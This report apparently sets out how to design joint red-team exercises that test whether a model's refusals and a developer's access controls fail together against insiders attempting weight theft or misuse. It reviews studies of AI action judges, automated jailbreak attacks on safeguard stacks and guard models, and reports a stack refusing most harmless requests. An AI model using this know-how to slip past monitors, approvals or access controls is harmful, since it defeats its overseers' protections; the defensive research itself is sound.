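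Bishop and Gates, in *Defining the Insider Threat*, reduce the problem to two kinds of violation: using legitimate access to violate the security policy, and obtaining unauthorised access. A joint test that counted only the second kind would record that the access control had held even if a safety tester used legitimate access to plan a theft. Failure therefore has to be defined by the policy's purpose. An access control fails when an insider, while pursuing the assigned task, uses a model, data or system in a way that the policy exists to prevent.

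Scorers can't apply this definition unless somebody has written the purpose down. For each task, the person responsible for the policy should state who may do what, with which system and for what reason. A policy might say, "Only the safety team may use this model, and only for tests that a second person has approved." A safety tester who uses the model for anything else has defeated the access control, even with a valid account. If the policy leaves the use to the account holder's judgement, a lenient scorer can say that a theft broke no rule, while a strict scorer can say that the company obviously didn't intend to allow theft.

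An approval counts only if someone with the authority to approve made the decision and knew what they were approving. Gupta and colleagues counted it as a violation when a model left a required approval field empty or filled it with a phrase such as "skip_approval". The access control has also failed if a person approves a request because of a false claim, even though the software has a valid approval on file.

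The team should report separately on campaigns in which the tester already held the permission. If misusing it counts as a failure, the access control fails in every campaign where the tester uses it for the task, and the joint failure rate among those campaigns equals the refusal's failure rate. These campaigns show what a trusted employee could do, but not whether the access control would stop someone without the permission.

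A campaign counts as a joint failure if it meets both definitions for the same task, in either order. If the model helps and the tester finds an open folder that the task doesn't require, only the refusal has failed. The insider may not succeed even after a joint failure, because the model may be willing to help but lack the skill. An insider can also succeed without a joint failure, for instance by getting improper access and then doing the work by hand.

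### Escalations and late detection

Some safeguards pass a request to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions and can return "allow", "warn", "review" or "block". Yang scored every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss, and the choice reversed five conclusions. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer is there to handle the request.

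A company testing its own safeguards can usually find out how each escalation ended, and scorers should use that outcome. The safeguard held if the reviewer rejected the action and failed if the reviewer approved it. It also failed if the action ran while the request was still waiting, because the review came too late to prevent it. An action still on hold when the campaign ends is the doubtful case. If the exercise includes no reviewers, every escalation falls into this group, and the difference between the lenient and strict results shows how much the company depends on people it hasn't tested.

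To judge whether detection came too late, the team should define a *point of harm* for each task, after which detection can no longer undo the damage. This could be the moment when a harmless file standing in for the model's weights leaves the company's network. Suppose an insider gets improper access at 10:00 and the file leaves at 10:20. If a security officer revokes the access at 10:45, the access control has failed under any scoring rule. If the officer revokes it at 10:15, the insider has not succeeded end to end, and a lenient scorer may say that the access control held. A strict scorer would still call it a failure, because the improper access lasted 15 minutes.

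The important time is when somebody stops the insider, not when an alert goes off. Detection after the harm is still worth recording, since it may deter other insiders and help the company respond.

### Two sets of rules, fixed in advance

The table gives a lenient and a strict rule for the cases scorers are most likely to dispute. Each verdict applies to whichever safeguard the case concerns.

| What happened | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
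|---|---|---|
| The model refused in words but took or attempted the action | Failed | Failed |
| The model completed some of the steps that needed its help | Held | Failed |
| Each part looked harmless, but together they advanced the task | Held | Failed |
| The insider used a valid permission for a purpose the policy rules out | Failed | Failed |
| The insider misused a valid permission that the policy leaves to the holder's judgement | Held | Failed |
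| The action was still on hold for a reviewer when the campaign ended | Held | Failed |
| Somebody revoked improper access before the point of harm | Held | Failed |
| Somebody detected the insider after the point of harm | Failed | Failed |

The team should write down both rules before the first campaign, state which one will produce the main result, and report results under both. Anyone who chooses after seeing the data can pick the rule that makes the results look better, perhaps without noticing. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded their hypotheses before their first run and listed two later departures from the plan. A team that has to change a rule midway can also report the change, and rescore the earlier campaigns under the new rule.

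Honest campaigns, in which testers do only legitimate work, are a good check on the rules for what counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues' rules wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless requests, depending on the model. If honest campaigns trigger "failures" at a similar rate, some of the failures in the real exercise are probably false too.

Different people should score the two safeguards, and neither should know the other's verdict. A scorer who has just read a transcript of the model helping with a theft may be quicker to decide that the approver was careless, which would make the safeguards look more dependent than they are. Scorers also need a way to record that they can't tell. When the automated grader that Alotaibi and Ahmed used declined to judge a response, they sent the response to a second grader instead of counting it as safe, and they also reported the range of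 results that the undecided cases allowed. Scorers should handle a campaign with missing logs the same way.

The lenient and strict rules can lead to different conclusions about dependence from the same campaigns. Suppose that in 200 campaigns, under the lenient rule, the refusal fails in 30, the access control in 20 and both in 3. Independence predicts 3 joint failures (200 × 0.15 × 0.10). In 20 of the remaining campaigns, both safeguards passed the request to the same reviewer, who had not answered when the campaign ended. The strict rule counts these as joint failures, so the refusal fails in 50 campaigns, the access control in 40 and both in 23. Independence predicts only 10 joint failures at those rates. The conclusion about independence therefore depends on what one reviewer would have decided, so the team should keep those 20 campaigns open until the reviewer answers.

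## What measurements of layered AI safeguards have found

A search of recent research papers found no exercise in which people playing insiders attacked a model's refusals and its developer's access controls together, although companies may have run such exercises without publishing them. A team planning a joint test needs a rough estimate of how often both safeguards will fail, if only to decide how many campaigns to run, and results from an earlier exercise would be the best guide.

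*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends that the US government fund regular exercises in which experts try to compromise AI systems at leading companies. The paper acknowledges that attacking a real training run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars in computing, and leaves open whether attacks on test infrastructure would be realistic enough. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers' reports include security red-teaming results and tests in which models try to get past the controls on them.

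Planners have to get numbers from other kinds of layered defence: software that checks what AI agents do, protections against jailbreaks, and a 1980s experiment on programs that different people wrote for the same task.

### Model judges and a list of rules

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a company's database with one command, so some companies check each action an agent proposes before it runs. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One check was a fixed list of 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were *judges*, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Three were Anthropic models and one was an OpenAI model.

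Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table compares how often both judges missed the same action with how often the rules and one of these judges missed the same one.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

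Of the 59 dangerous actions that one judge missed, the other judge also missed 29, or almost half. The rules missed only 7 of the 59 (12%), about the same as their miss rate on dangerous actions in general.

Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its mistakes overlapped with the other judges' mistakes about as much as the Anthropic judges' mistakes overlapped with each other. So a developer that has one model do the work and another screen access requests can't assume that buying the second model from a different company makes the two independent.

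A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions that got past them a further check would catch. When a request for human review counted as a miss, the rules caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22, although the rules and the judges had similar miss rates on average. Adding rules for cloud computing then cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack caught nothing more, because any three of the judges would already have stopped every dangerous action that the new rules caught. Similarly, a developer could improve an access control's test scores by blocking attacks that the model always refuses, without preventing any joint failures.

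### How far to trust the good result

The rule list is the closest thing to an access control in these studies, because it runs outside any model and always gives the same result for the same action. Its mistakes barely overlapped with a model's, which is encouraging, but there are several reasons not to rely on this finding.

The rules worked well only on the kinds of actions their developers had prepared them for. Yang's actions came from three collections. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing failures on another, and the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two. In the third, which covered areas the default rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). A check that misses half of all dangerous actions also lets through about half of what the other check misses, even if the two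 are independent. Access controls may have the same weakness when a company introduces a new internal tool before deciding who may use it for what.

The rules and judges also looked less independent on data from another team. Of 558 risky shell commands, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407, counting requests for review as misses. For each judge, the number of commands that it and the rules both missed was roughly midway between the number expected if their misses were independent and the largest number their miss rates allowed. Much of this overlap seemed to occur because some commands were hard for every check to recognise.

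In the original data, Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they were independent. The rules and the judge both missed only seven of 560 actions, too few to settle the question, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang had fixed a test for independence before collecting the new judges' verdicts, though after seeing results from an earlier set. To pass, the odds that the rules missed an action when the judge missed it had to be between half and twice the odds when the judge caught it. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it as too weak because two judges that clearly tended to fail together also passed.

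The scoring of requests for human review, which reversed five of Yang's conclusions, mattered mainly because of one judge. The OpenAI model asked for review on 47 of the dangerous actions, while the other judges did so on between 2 and 17. Counting those requests as catches had five effects:

- The model's miss rate was 1.4%, which made it the most accurate judge. Otherwise it was 9.8%, which was ordinary.
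- Its mistakes seemed to overlap less with the other judges' mistakes.
- It seemed to add 21 catches to the three Anthropic judges, but 8 of those were only requests for review.
- The apparent benefit of mixing companies was about twice as large.
- Only 6 of 12 comparisons significantly favoured pairing a judge with the rules over pairing it with another judge. All 12 did when requests for review counted as misses.

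Each change flattered the judge that passed on the most decisions.

Yang also found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches for which Yang had requested Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those 50, the switch showed only in a field in the record of each call. In a joint test, an unnoticed switch like this could lead testers to attribute a failed refusal to the insider's strategy when the different model caused it.

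The biggest limitation is that nobody was trying to beat the checks. People prepared the actions in advance, some with a model's help, and nobody revised them after seeing what the checks blocked. Somebody who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then try to persuade the judge. Yang warns developers not to treat the near-independence of rules and judges as protection against such a person.

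### Some requests get past almost anything

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. They put seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

- a filter for unlikely-looking text
- a simpler statistical check for odd strings of characters
- a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
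- two detectors that read the protected model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that sends the model several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority response

The attacker was a program that had information about which safeguard it faced. It put combinations of ready-made sentences in front of each request, kept the combinations that worked best, and varied them over 30 rounds. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times from different random starting points.

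The attack got harmful answers from an unprotected Vicuna 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the garbled copies to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested whether the same requests got past different safeguards. They used a correlation that is 0 when two sets of successes are independent and 1 when they are identical. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this overlap was present without any safeguard. When they repeated the attack on unprotected Vicuna, the successes of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and the three comparisons ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded that average by less than 0.03.

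The correlation came largely from differences among the requests. The model answered some readily and resisted others, whichever safeguard was in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request had succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%. Another method of calculating the share due to the requests gave 83%.

When the same easy requests get through every layer, the safeguards are not independent, and the developer has less protection than multiplying their failure rates would predict, whatever the reason for the overlap. Replacing one of these safeguards with a different-looking one may not help much, because the easy requests would probably get past the replacement too.

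The share that difficulty explains varies too much to apply one system's figure to another. It was only 34% on Llama-2, and for Yang's judges it ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored reviews. Small studies can also mislead, as on Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The correlation between unprotected runs was 0.50, 0.24 or 0.17, depending on which two runs Alotaibi and Ahmed compared. Their first two runs seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result, but that confirmation disappeared when they added the third. A developer with strong refusals should expect the same problem, because a test that produces few failures gives little evidence about whether those failures overlap.

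Refusals and access controls could also both be easier to defeat on some tasks than on others. A company will probably put its tightest permissions around its most dangerous models and data, and train its models to refuse most firmly on the same subjects. Suppose each safeguard fails in 2% of campaigns on closely guarded tasks and 18% on lightly guarded ones, independently within each group. If half the campaigns fall in each group, each safeguard fails in 10% overall. Both fail in 1.64%, rather than the 1% given by multiplying the overall rates. This dependence comes entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks, without any common cause from the team's list.

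A safeguard that does nothing can also distort the result. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, the outcomes for two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so both passed on whatever Vicuna answered. On Llama-2, one of the internal detectors blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed the outcomes, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed could detect these problems only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard.

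### Whole stacks did worse than their parts suggested

A developer that has tested each safeguard separately may want to use those results to estimate how well the whole stack will do. The obvious estimate is task overlap, the share of requests on which the attacker beat every safeguard when each was tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacking the assembled stack.

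| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Success against the whole stack | Success against the best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2, six safeguards without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

With all seven safeguards in place, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. Without the guard model, the other six failed clearly more often than estimated on both models. On Vicuna, those six improved on the best single safeguard by 7 percentage points, instead of the 17 that the separate tests implied. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

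Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions, because a safeguard that changes the prompt or the model's instructions also changes what the next one has to deal with. But part of the gap is probably chance. The estimate requires the attacker to succeed in several separate random searches, whereas beating the assembled stack takes only one. For example, two attacks on unprotected Vicuna, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, even though there is no safeguard to beat. That 7-point difference is about as large as the gaps Alotaibi and Ahmed found for their four pairs. Whatever the cause, a developer that relied on the estimate would have claimed more protection than it had.

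The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interactions. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 different requests between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from a benchmark for excessive refusal. These tests involved no attacker searching for a way through, so random luck in the search can't explain the 23 additional refusals.

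Few companies would tolerate an internal tool that refuses 83% of legitimate work. Staff would ask for exemptions or for a model with fewer refusals, and each exemption could become a way around both safeguards. A low joint failure rate is much less impressive if honest testers can't finish their work either.

The results also depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried another automated attacker, a language model that reworded its requests based on the target's replies. It made only about 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the original program, and did far worse against six of the seven safeguards. But it got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original program. The guard model was good at recognising prompts padded with suspicious framing sentences but less good at spotting harmful requests phrased in innocent words. Someone who tested with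 only the first attacker would have greatly overestimated the guard model, which was the best safeguard in the stack.

### The 1986 experiment and its critics

Engineers were asking whether different protections fail independently long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft. Calculations of the method's reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

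Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson accepted it only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

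Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others handled only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so it would not have helped as a backup for that fault.

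Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. They added that they had never called the method useless, and had claimed only that independence failed for one particular problem, so predictions that assumed it might be too optimistic.

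P.G. Bishop, an engineer at the consultancy Adelard, gave a stronger reason for caution about the result in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). He noted that the missile program combined many conditions with "or". If any one condition is true, the combined answer is true, and a mistake about another condition stays hidden. Inputs that expose a hidden mistake in one program tend to expose hidden mistakes in the others too. Simultaneous failures can therefore be common even if the underlying mistakes are independent, and Bishop thought this task might be close to a worst case.

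But failures still overlapped in experiments where mistakes were likely to be caught. In the NASA study, a vote among three programs reduced failures by a factor of only about four, on average, compared with a single program. A later flight-control experiment, with more thorough testing and fewer shared mistakes, reduced them by a factor of about 13. Better engineering helped, as Avizienis had argued it would, but his side had not shown that it made failures independent.

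Bishop also describes Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 theory that if some inputs are harder than others for every program, the programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if their developers never communicate. Alotaibi and Ahmed found much the same pattern with easy and hard requests. But Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that two programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. In Bishop's example from nuclear reactor software, one program's fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other's only a wrong "0", so they were never wrong together.

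That second possibility is a reason for some optimism about refusals and access controls. Clever wording can get around a model's refusals, but it has no effect on software that checks whether an account belongs to a group. An employee with a valid permission and a bad purpose will pass the software check, but may have to reveal that purpose to the model to get useful help.

AI has made Knight and Leveson's experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, including programs written in different languages by agents from different companies.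 Voting still greatly reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

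### What to expect from refusals and access controls

None of these studies has all the features of a joint test with insiders.

| | Yang | Alotaibi and Ahmed | Knight and Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Rules and model judges | Seven jailbreak safeguards | 27 programs for one task |
| Attacker | None | Automated, and aware of the safeguards | None |
| Counterpart of a trained refusal | A judge's decision to block | The protected model's own refusals | None |
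| Counterpart of an access control | The rule list, loosely | None | None |
| Human approvers | None | None | None |
| Ways for one act to disable several layers | None | None | None |

Yang's pairing of rules with a judge is the closest match, because it combines a model with something that works in a completely different way. But the rules check the content of an action, whereas an access control mainly checks who is making the request and what they may use. Yang did not test mechanisms that check whether an agent has permission to act. No action in Yang's collections could rewrite the rules, replace the judge with a weaker model or deceive an approver, which is what makes an insider dangerous.

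A planner can use Yang's result as a starting point for strategies that involve none of the common causes on the team's list. The joint failure rate for these strategies may be close to the product of the single-layer rates, or somewhat higher if the tasks vary in difficulty. A strategy that exploits a common cause needs a separate estimate. For instance, if a permission also gives access to a helpful-only model, the joint failure rate will be close to the access control's own failure rate.

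Planners should not apply the multiples from these studies to other systems, because the highest possible multiple depends on how often each check fails. Yang's two judges failed together nearly five times as often as independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson's programs about ten times as often, but that doesn't make the programs twice as dependent. If two checks each miss 10.5% of actions, they can fail together at most about 9.5 times as often as predicted, which happens when they miss exactly the same actions. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs could reach a multiple of 1,000.

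A safer measure is the share of campaigns beating the refusal that also beat the access control. Suppose a team runs 200 campaigns, the refusal fails in 20 of them, and the access control fails in about 12% of all campaigns. The team should expect two or three joint failures if the safeguards are as unrelated as Yang's rules and judge, and about ten if they overlap as much as Yang's two judges. Running 200 campaigns would probably be enough to tell these two cases apart, but not to distinguish independence from a mild dependence that produces four joint failures.

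Measuring how often both safeguards fail together gets harder as the safeguards get stronger. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If a developer's refusals and access controls each failed independently once in a thousand campaigns, the developer would need about a million campaigns to expect one joint failure, which is more than human testers can run.

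## Designing and running the exercise

Human testers can run only a few hundred campaigns, so each one has to provide a lot of information. Suppose a company plans 200 campaigns, 20 for each of ten strategies, and allows one working day per campaign. Six of the strategies each use one of the common causes on the team's list. The other four, such as rewording a request or borrowing a colleague's account, use none. If even those four beat both safeguards more often than they would if the safeguards failed independently, either the list is missing a cause or some tasks are easier than others.

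The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, offers an outline in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under it, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent and who might try it, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The principles separate system safeguards, which restrain people who can already use a model, from access safeguards, which keep people away from the model. A developer may red-team them together or one at a time. A test of insiders also has to cover security against model theft, which the principles leave out. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations are narrower still, focusing mostly on the model and leaving out access controls.

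### Choosing stand-in tasks

Each task uses a harmless stand-in, such as a file of random numbers stored where the weights would be, so that nobody steals real weights during the exercise. The stand-in has to need the same permissions and approvals as the real weights, and the model has to refuse a direct request for it about as often as it refuses one for the weights.

Permissions are easy to copy and check. Refusals are harder, because the model may recognise that the stand-in file is worthless, or its training may never have covered anything like it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that a developer justify a lower-risk substitute by showing that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitute just as thoroughly. The company can also measure how closely the refusals match by having a small group put plain versions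 of the real and stand-in requests to the model, with no tools connected and no attempt at persuasion. If the model refuses 97 of 100 real requests and 95 of 100 stand-ins, the stand-ins are close enough. If it refuses only 60 of the stand-ins, testers will get past its refusals too easily.

Clymer and colleagues would accept a stand-in task that is easier than the real one, since a model that refuses the easy task will probably refuse the hard one too. This is sensibly cautious for testing one safeguard, but unsuitable for measuring dependence between two. If the refusal fails in nearly every campaign, the joint failure rate will be close to the access control's own failure rate whether or not the two are linked, so the test will show almost nothing about dependence.

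The company in the example writes 20 tasks. Each needs both the model's help and some forbidden access, so a tester can't finish by beating only one safeguard. The tasks cover different stages of a theft or misuse, roughly in the proportions a real insider would need. The team also records how closely the company guards the real version of each task. The people who build the safeguards don't see the tasks beforehand, so they can't tune the safeguards to pass. Even good substitute tasks leave a gap between the test and reality, and Wang and colleagues advise testers to allow for a larger gap when they use substitutes.

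### Recruiting testers and giving them a role

A tester who plays a research engineer needs a research engineer's accounts, group memberships, documents and AI agents. Clymer and colleagues say that red-teamers should have at least as much access and information as the people they imitate. They had amateurs outside the company in mind, but an insider knows much more, including which approver is on holiday, which rule everybody ignores and what an ordinary request looks like. Outside testers will need several weeks of briefing to learn this. OpenAI set a precedent for giving outsiders deep access when it provided the AI Security Institute with helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance for tests of its protections against biological misuse.

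Current staff need no briefing, but they may not try hard. Those who own shares in the company lose money if their findings delay a product, and few people enjoy deceiving colleagues. Clymer and colleagues recommend using testers without equity, paying them a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. In a joint test, this last step should happen during a pilot, because dropping weak testers midway through the exercise would make the safeguards appear to weaken over time.

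Banks also choose between their own staff and outside testers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets rules for the test attacks that large financial firms must commission on themselves. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Firms may use staff who have worked there for the past 12 months, but they must use outsiders for every third test. An AI company could combine the two by having an outsider run the campaign and a former employee advise on how the company works.

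### Assigning strategies and keeping people apart

If testers choose their own strategies, the best testers may all pick the same one, making it look stronger than it is. The company therefore assigns strategies at random from those that fit each tester's role, since a personnel manager, for example, can't plausibly retrain a model.

In the example, ten testers form two groups of five, one technical and one administrative. Each group uses the five strategies that suit its roles. Every tester attempts all 20 tasks once and uses each of the group's strategies four times. The schedule pairs every strategy with every task exactly once, so no strategy looks strong merely because it was tried on easier tasks. A random draw assigns each tester a row of the schedule. Comparisons of strategies are weaker between groups than within them, because the testers differ as well as the strategies.

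All 200 campaigns run regardless of early results. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that tries one effective attack and stops will report a 100% failure rate, while a team that adds 99 useless attacks will report 1% for the same model. Fixing the number of campaigns for each strategy prevents this. Repeating campaigns also guards against random variation in the model's responses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their models the same prompts again, with the deliberate randomness in wording turned off, 6.3% of the responses still differed.

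Testers should not compare notes until the campaigns are over, because sharing tips makes the safeguards' failures look more related than they are. The same problem arose in an early version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which let separate automated attacks draw on the same stream of random numbers. Where a safeguard didn't interfere, the attacks repeated the same steps, so the safeguards appeared to share failures that really came from the shared search.

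The exercise also needs five teams that have little contact with each other: the people who devise strategies, the testers, the defenders, the scorers and a small control team that knows everything. For banks, the European Commission requires the people who devise strategies to be separate from the testers, even when both work for the same contractor.

### When the first safeguard ends the campaign

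The hardest part of the design is that one safeguard usually hides how the other would have performed. Suppose testers always go to the model first and give up when it refuses. The model refuses in 160 of the 200 campaigns. In the other 40, testers go on to the access control and beat it 12 times.

The company now knows that both safeguards failed in 12 of the 200 campaigns (6%) and that the refusal failed in 40 (20%). But it doesn't know how often the access control would have failed in the other 160, which never reached it. If it would have held in all of them, its failure rate is 6%, and independent failures would coincide in 1.2% of campaigns. If it would have failed in all of them, its failure rate is 86%, and independent failures would coincide in 17.2%. The observed 6% is between these two figures, so the safeguards may fail together more or less often than chance predicts. Running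 more campaigns in the same way would not show which, because the access control would still go untested whenever the refusal held.

One solution is to let the campaign continue after a refusal, with the control team supplying what the model withheld. If the access control then fails in another 18 of the 160 campaigns where the model refused, it has failed in 30 of 200 campaigns overall, or 15%. If the two failures were independent, they would occur together in 3% of campaigns, half the observed rate.

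Tests of banks use the same device. The European Commission calls it a "leg-up": information or access from the control team that lets testers carry on when they are stuck and have no reasonable alternative. The testers prepare for leg-ups in their plan before the attack begins. In a joint test, leg-ups follow every block, so they need stricter rules:

- Every tester who moves on from the model receives the same prepared file of help, including those whose model complied. Otherwise some would attack the access control with better help than others.
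- A leg-up never supplies whatever would defeat the other safeguard. If a tester fails to get a permission that comes with a helpful-only model, the campaign continues with the ordinary model, because that is what the insider would still have.
- If a refusal would normally alert a reviewer, the control team logs the alert and holds it back, so that the access control faces the strategy on its own.

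Letting testers continue after a block changes how they behave. A real insider who meets a refusal may panic, wait a month or give up, whereas a tester who expects help getting past it has little reason to be careful. Clymer and colleagues faced this problem with account bans. They proposed telling testers when they would have been banned, letting them continue and adding a time penalty to their scores. Deducting part of the bonus after each block would have a similar effect.

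The order of the safeguards also matters. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same safeguards in a different order as a different system. For strategies that work in either order, the company can start ten campaigns with the model and ten with the access request.

### Running four arms

The other solution is to compare four groups of campaigns, or *arms*: both safeguards on, the refusal alone, the access control alone, and neither. The company removes the refusal by giving testers a helpful-only model, and removes the access control by granting them the permissions. A block ends the campaign, as it might in real life, so testers get no leg-ups that would distort behaviour.

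Each single-safeguard arm gives that safeguard's failure rate, and the arm with both gives the joint failure rate. But these rates come from different campaigns, and testers behave differently in each arm. Testers given a whole day can spend all of it on a single safeguard but must divide it between two. Suppose they beat the refusal alone in 30% of campaigns and the access control alone in 25%. If the safeguards failed independently, both would fail in 7.5% of campaigns, so the 6% in the example would suggest that they fail together slightly less often than expected by chance. The continued campaigns showed the opposite, because they measured both safeguards under the same conditions. Allowing half a day per safeguard in every arm removes most of this distortion.

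The four arms show two things that continuation can't. The arm with neither safeguard shows whether the tasks are possible at all. If testers complete only 15 of 40 tasks there, many of the safeguards' apparent successes in the other arms are just tasks that were too hard. The arm with only the access control shows how much a model that doesn't refuse helps an insider get past that control. If the access control fails much more often in this arm than in the continued campaigns, with the same time allowed, the refusals have been protecting it.

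People who have already succeeded at a task in an easy arm carry what they learned into the harder ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately created a similar advantage by starting each attack on a safeguard from prompts that had worked on the bare model. The attacks on safeguards therefore involved more searching than the attacks they were compared with. To limit carryover, human testers need a random order of arms and a new task in each.

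A company that can run only one design should choose continuation, because every campaign then produces a result for both safeguards. The company in the example can run more than one, so it recruits ten more testers. Each of them runs four campaigns in each of the four arms and then four in a fifth arm, described below. With 20 testers working at once, all 400 campaigns take about four weeks.

| Campaigns | Number | What they reveal | Main distortion |
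|---|---|---|---|
| Both on, continuing after a block | 200 | How each safeguard fares in the same campaign | Blocks cost the tester too little |
| Both on, ending at a block | 40 | Whether leg-ups changed behaviour before the first block | The second safeguard often goes untested |
| Refusal alone | 40 | The refusal's failure rate | Testers can concentrate on one target |
| Access control alone | 40 | Its failure rate when the model helps the insider | A helpful-only model may differ in other ways |
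| Neither | 40 | Whether the tasks are possible | Testers have no reason to hide |
| Both on, free choice | 40 | How often an insider with a free hand succeeds | Depends heavily on the testers' skill |

### Letting testers plan against both

Assigned strategies make the results comparable, but real insiders choose their own. In the free-choice arm, testers get a task, a role and a day to plan, and may then combine strategies, switch after a setback or invent something new. Both safeguards and all the alerts work normally. Testers get no help, and their campaign fails if a defender catches them.

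The free-choice arm is the only one that estimates the end-to-end success rate. It provides little evidence about dependence, but it can reveal gaps in the list of common causes. If free-choice testers keep succeeding in a way that none of the ten strategies covers, the list needs another row.

The free-choice campaigns come last so that the testers have some practice by then, because an employee with a grudge may have watched the approval process for years.

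### Replica or live systems

Most of the exercise should take place in an isolated copy of the company's models, permissions and approval software. Nobody should switch off both safeguards anywhere else. The European Commission requires banks to test live systems because this is more realistic, and acknowledges that it could crash them or expose data, but banks don't have to turn off their defences for the test.

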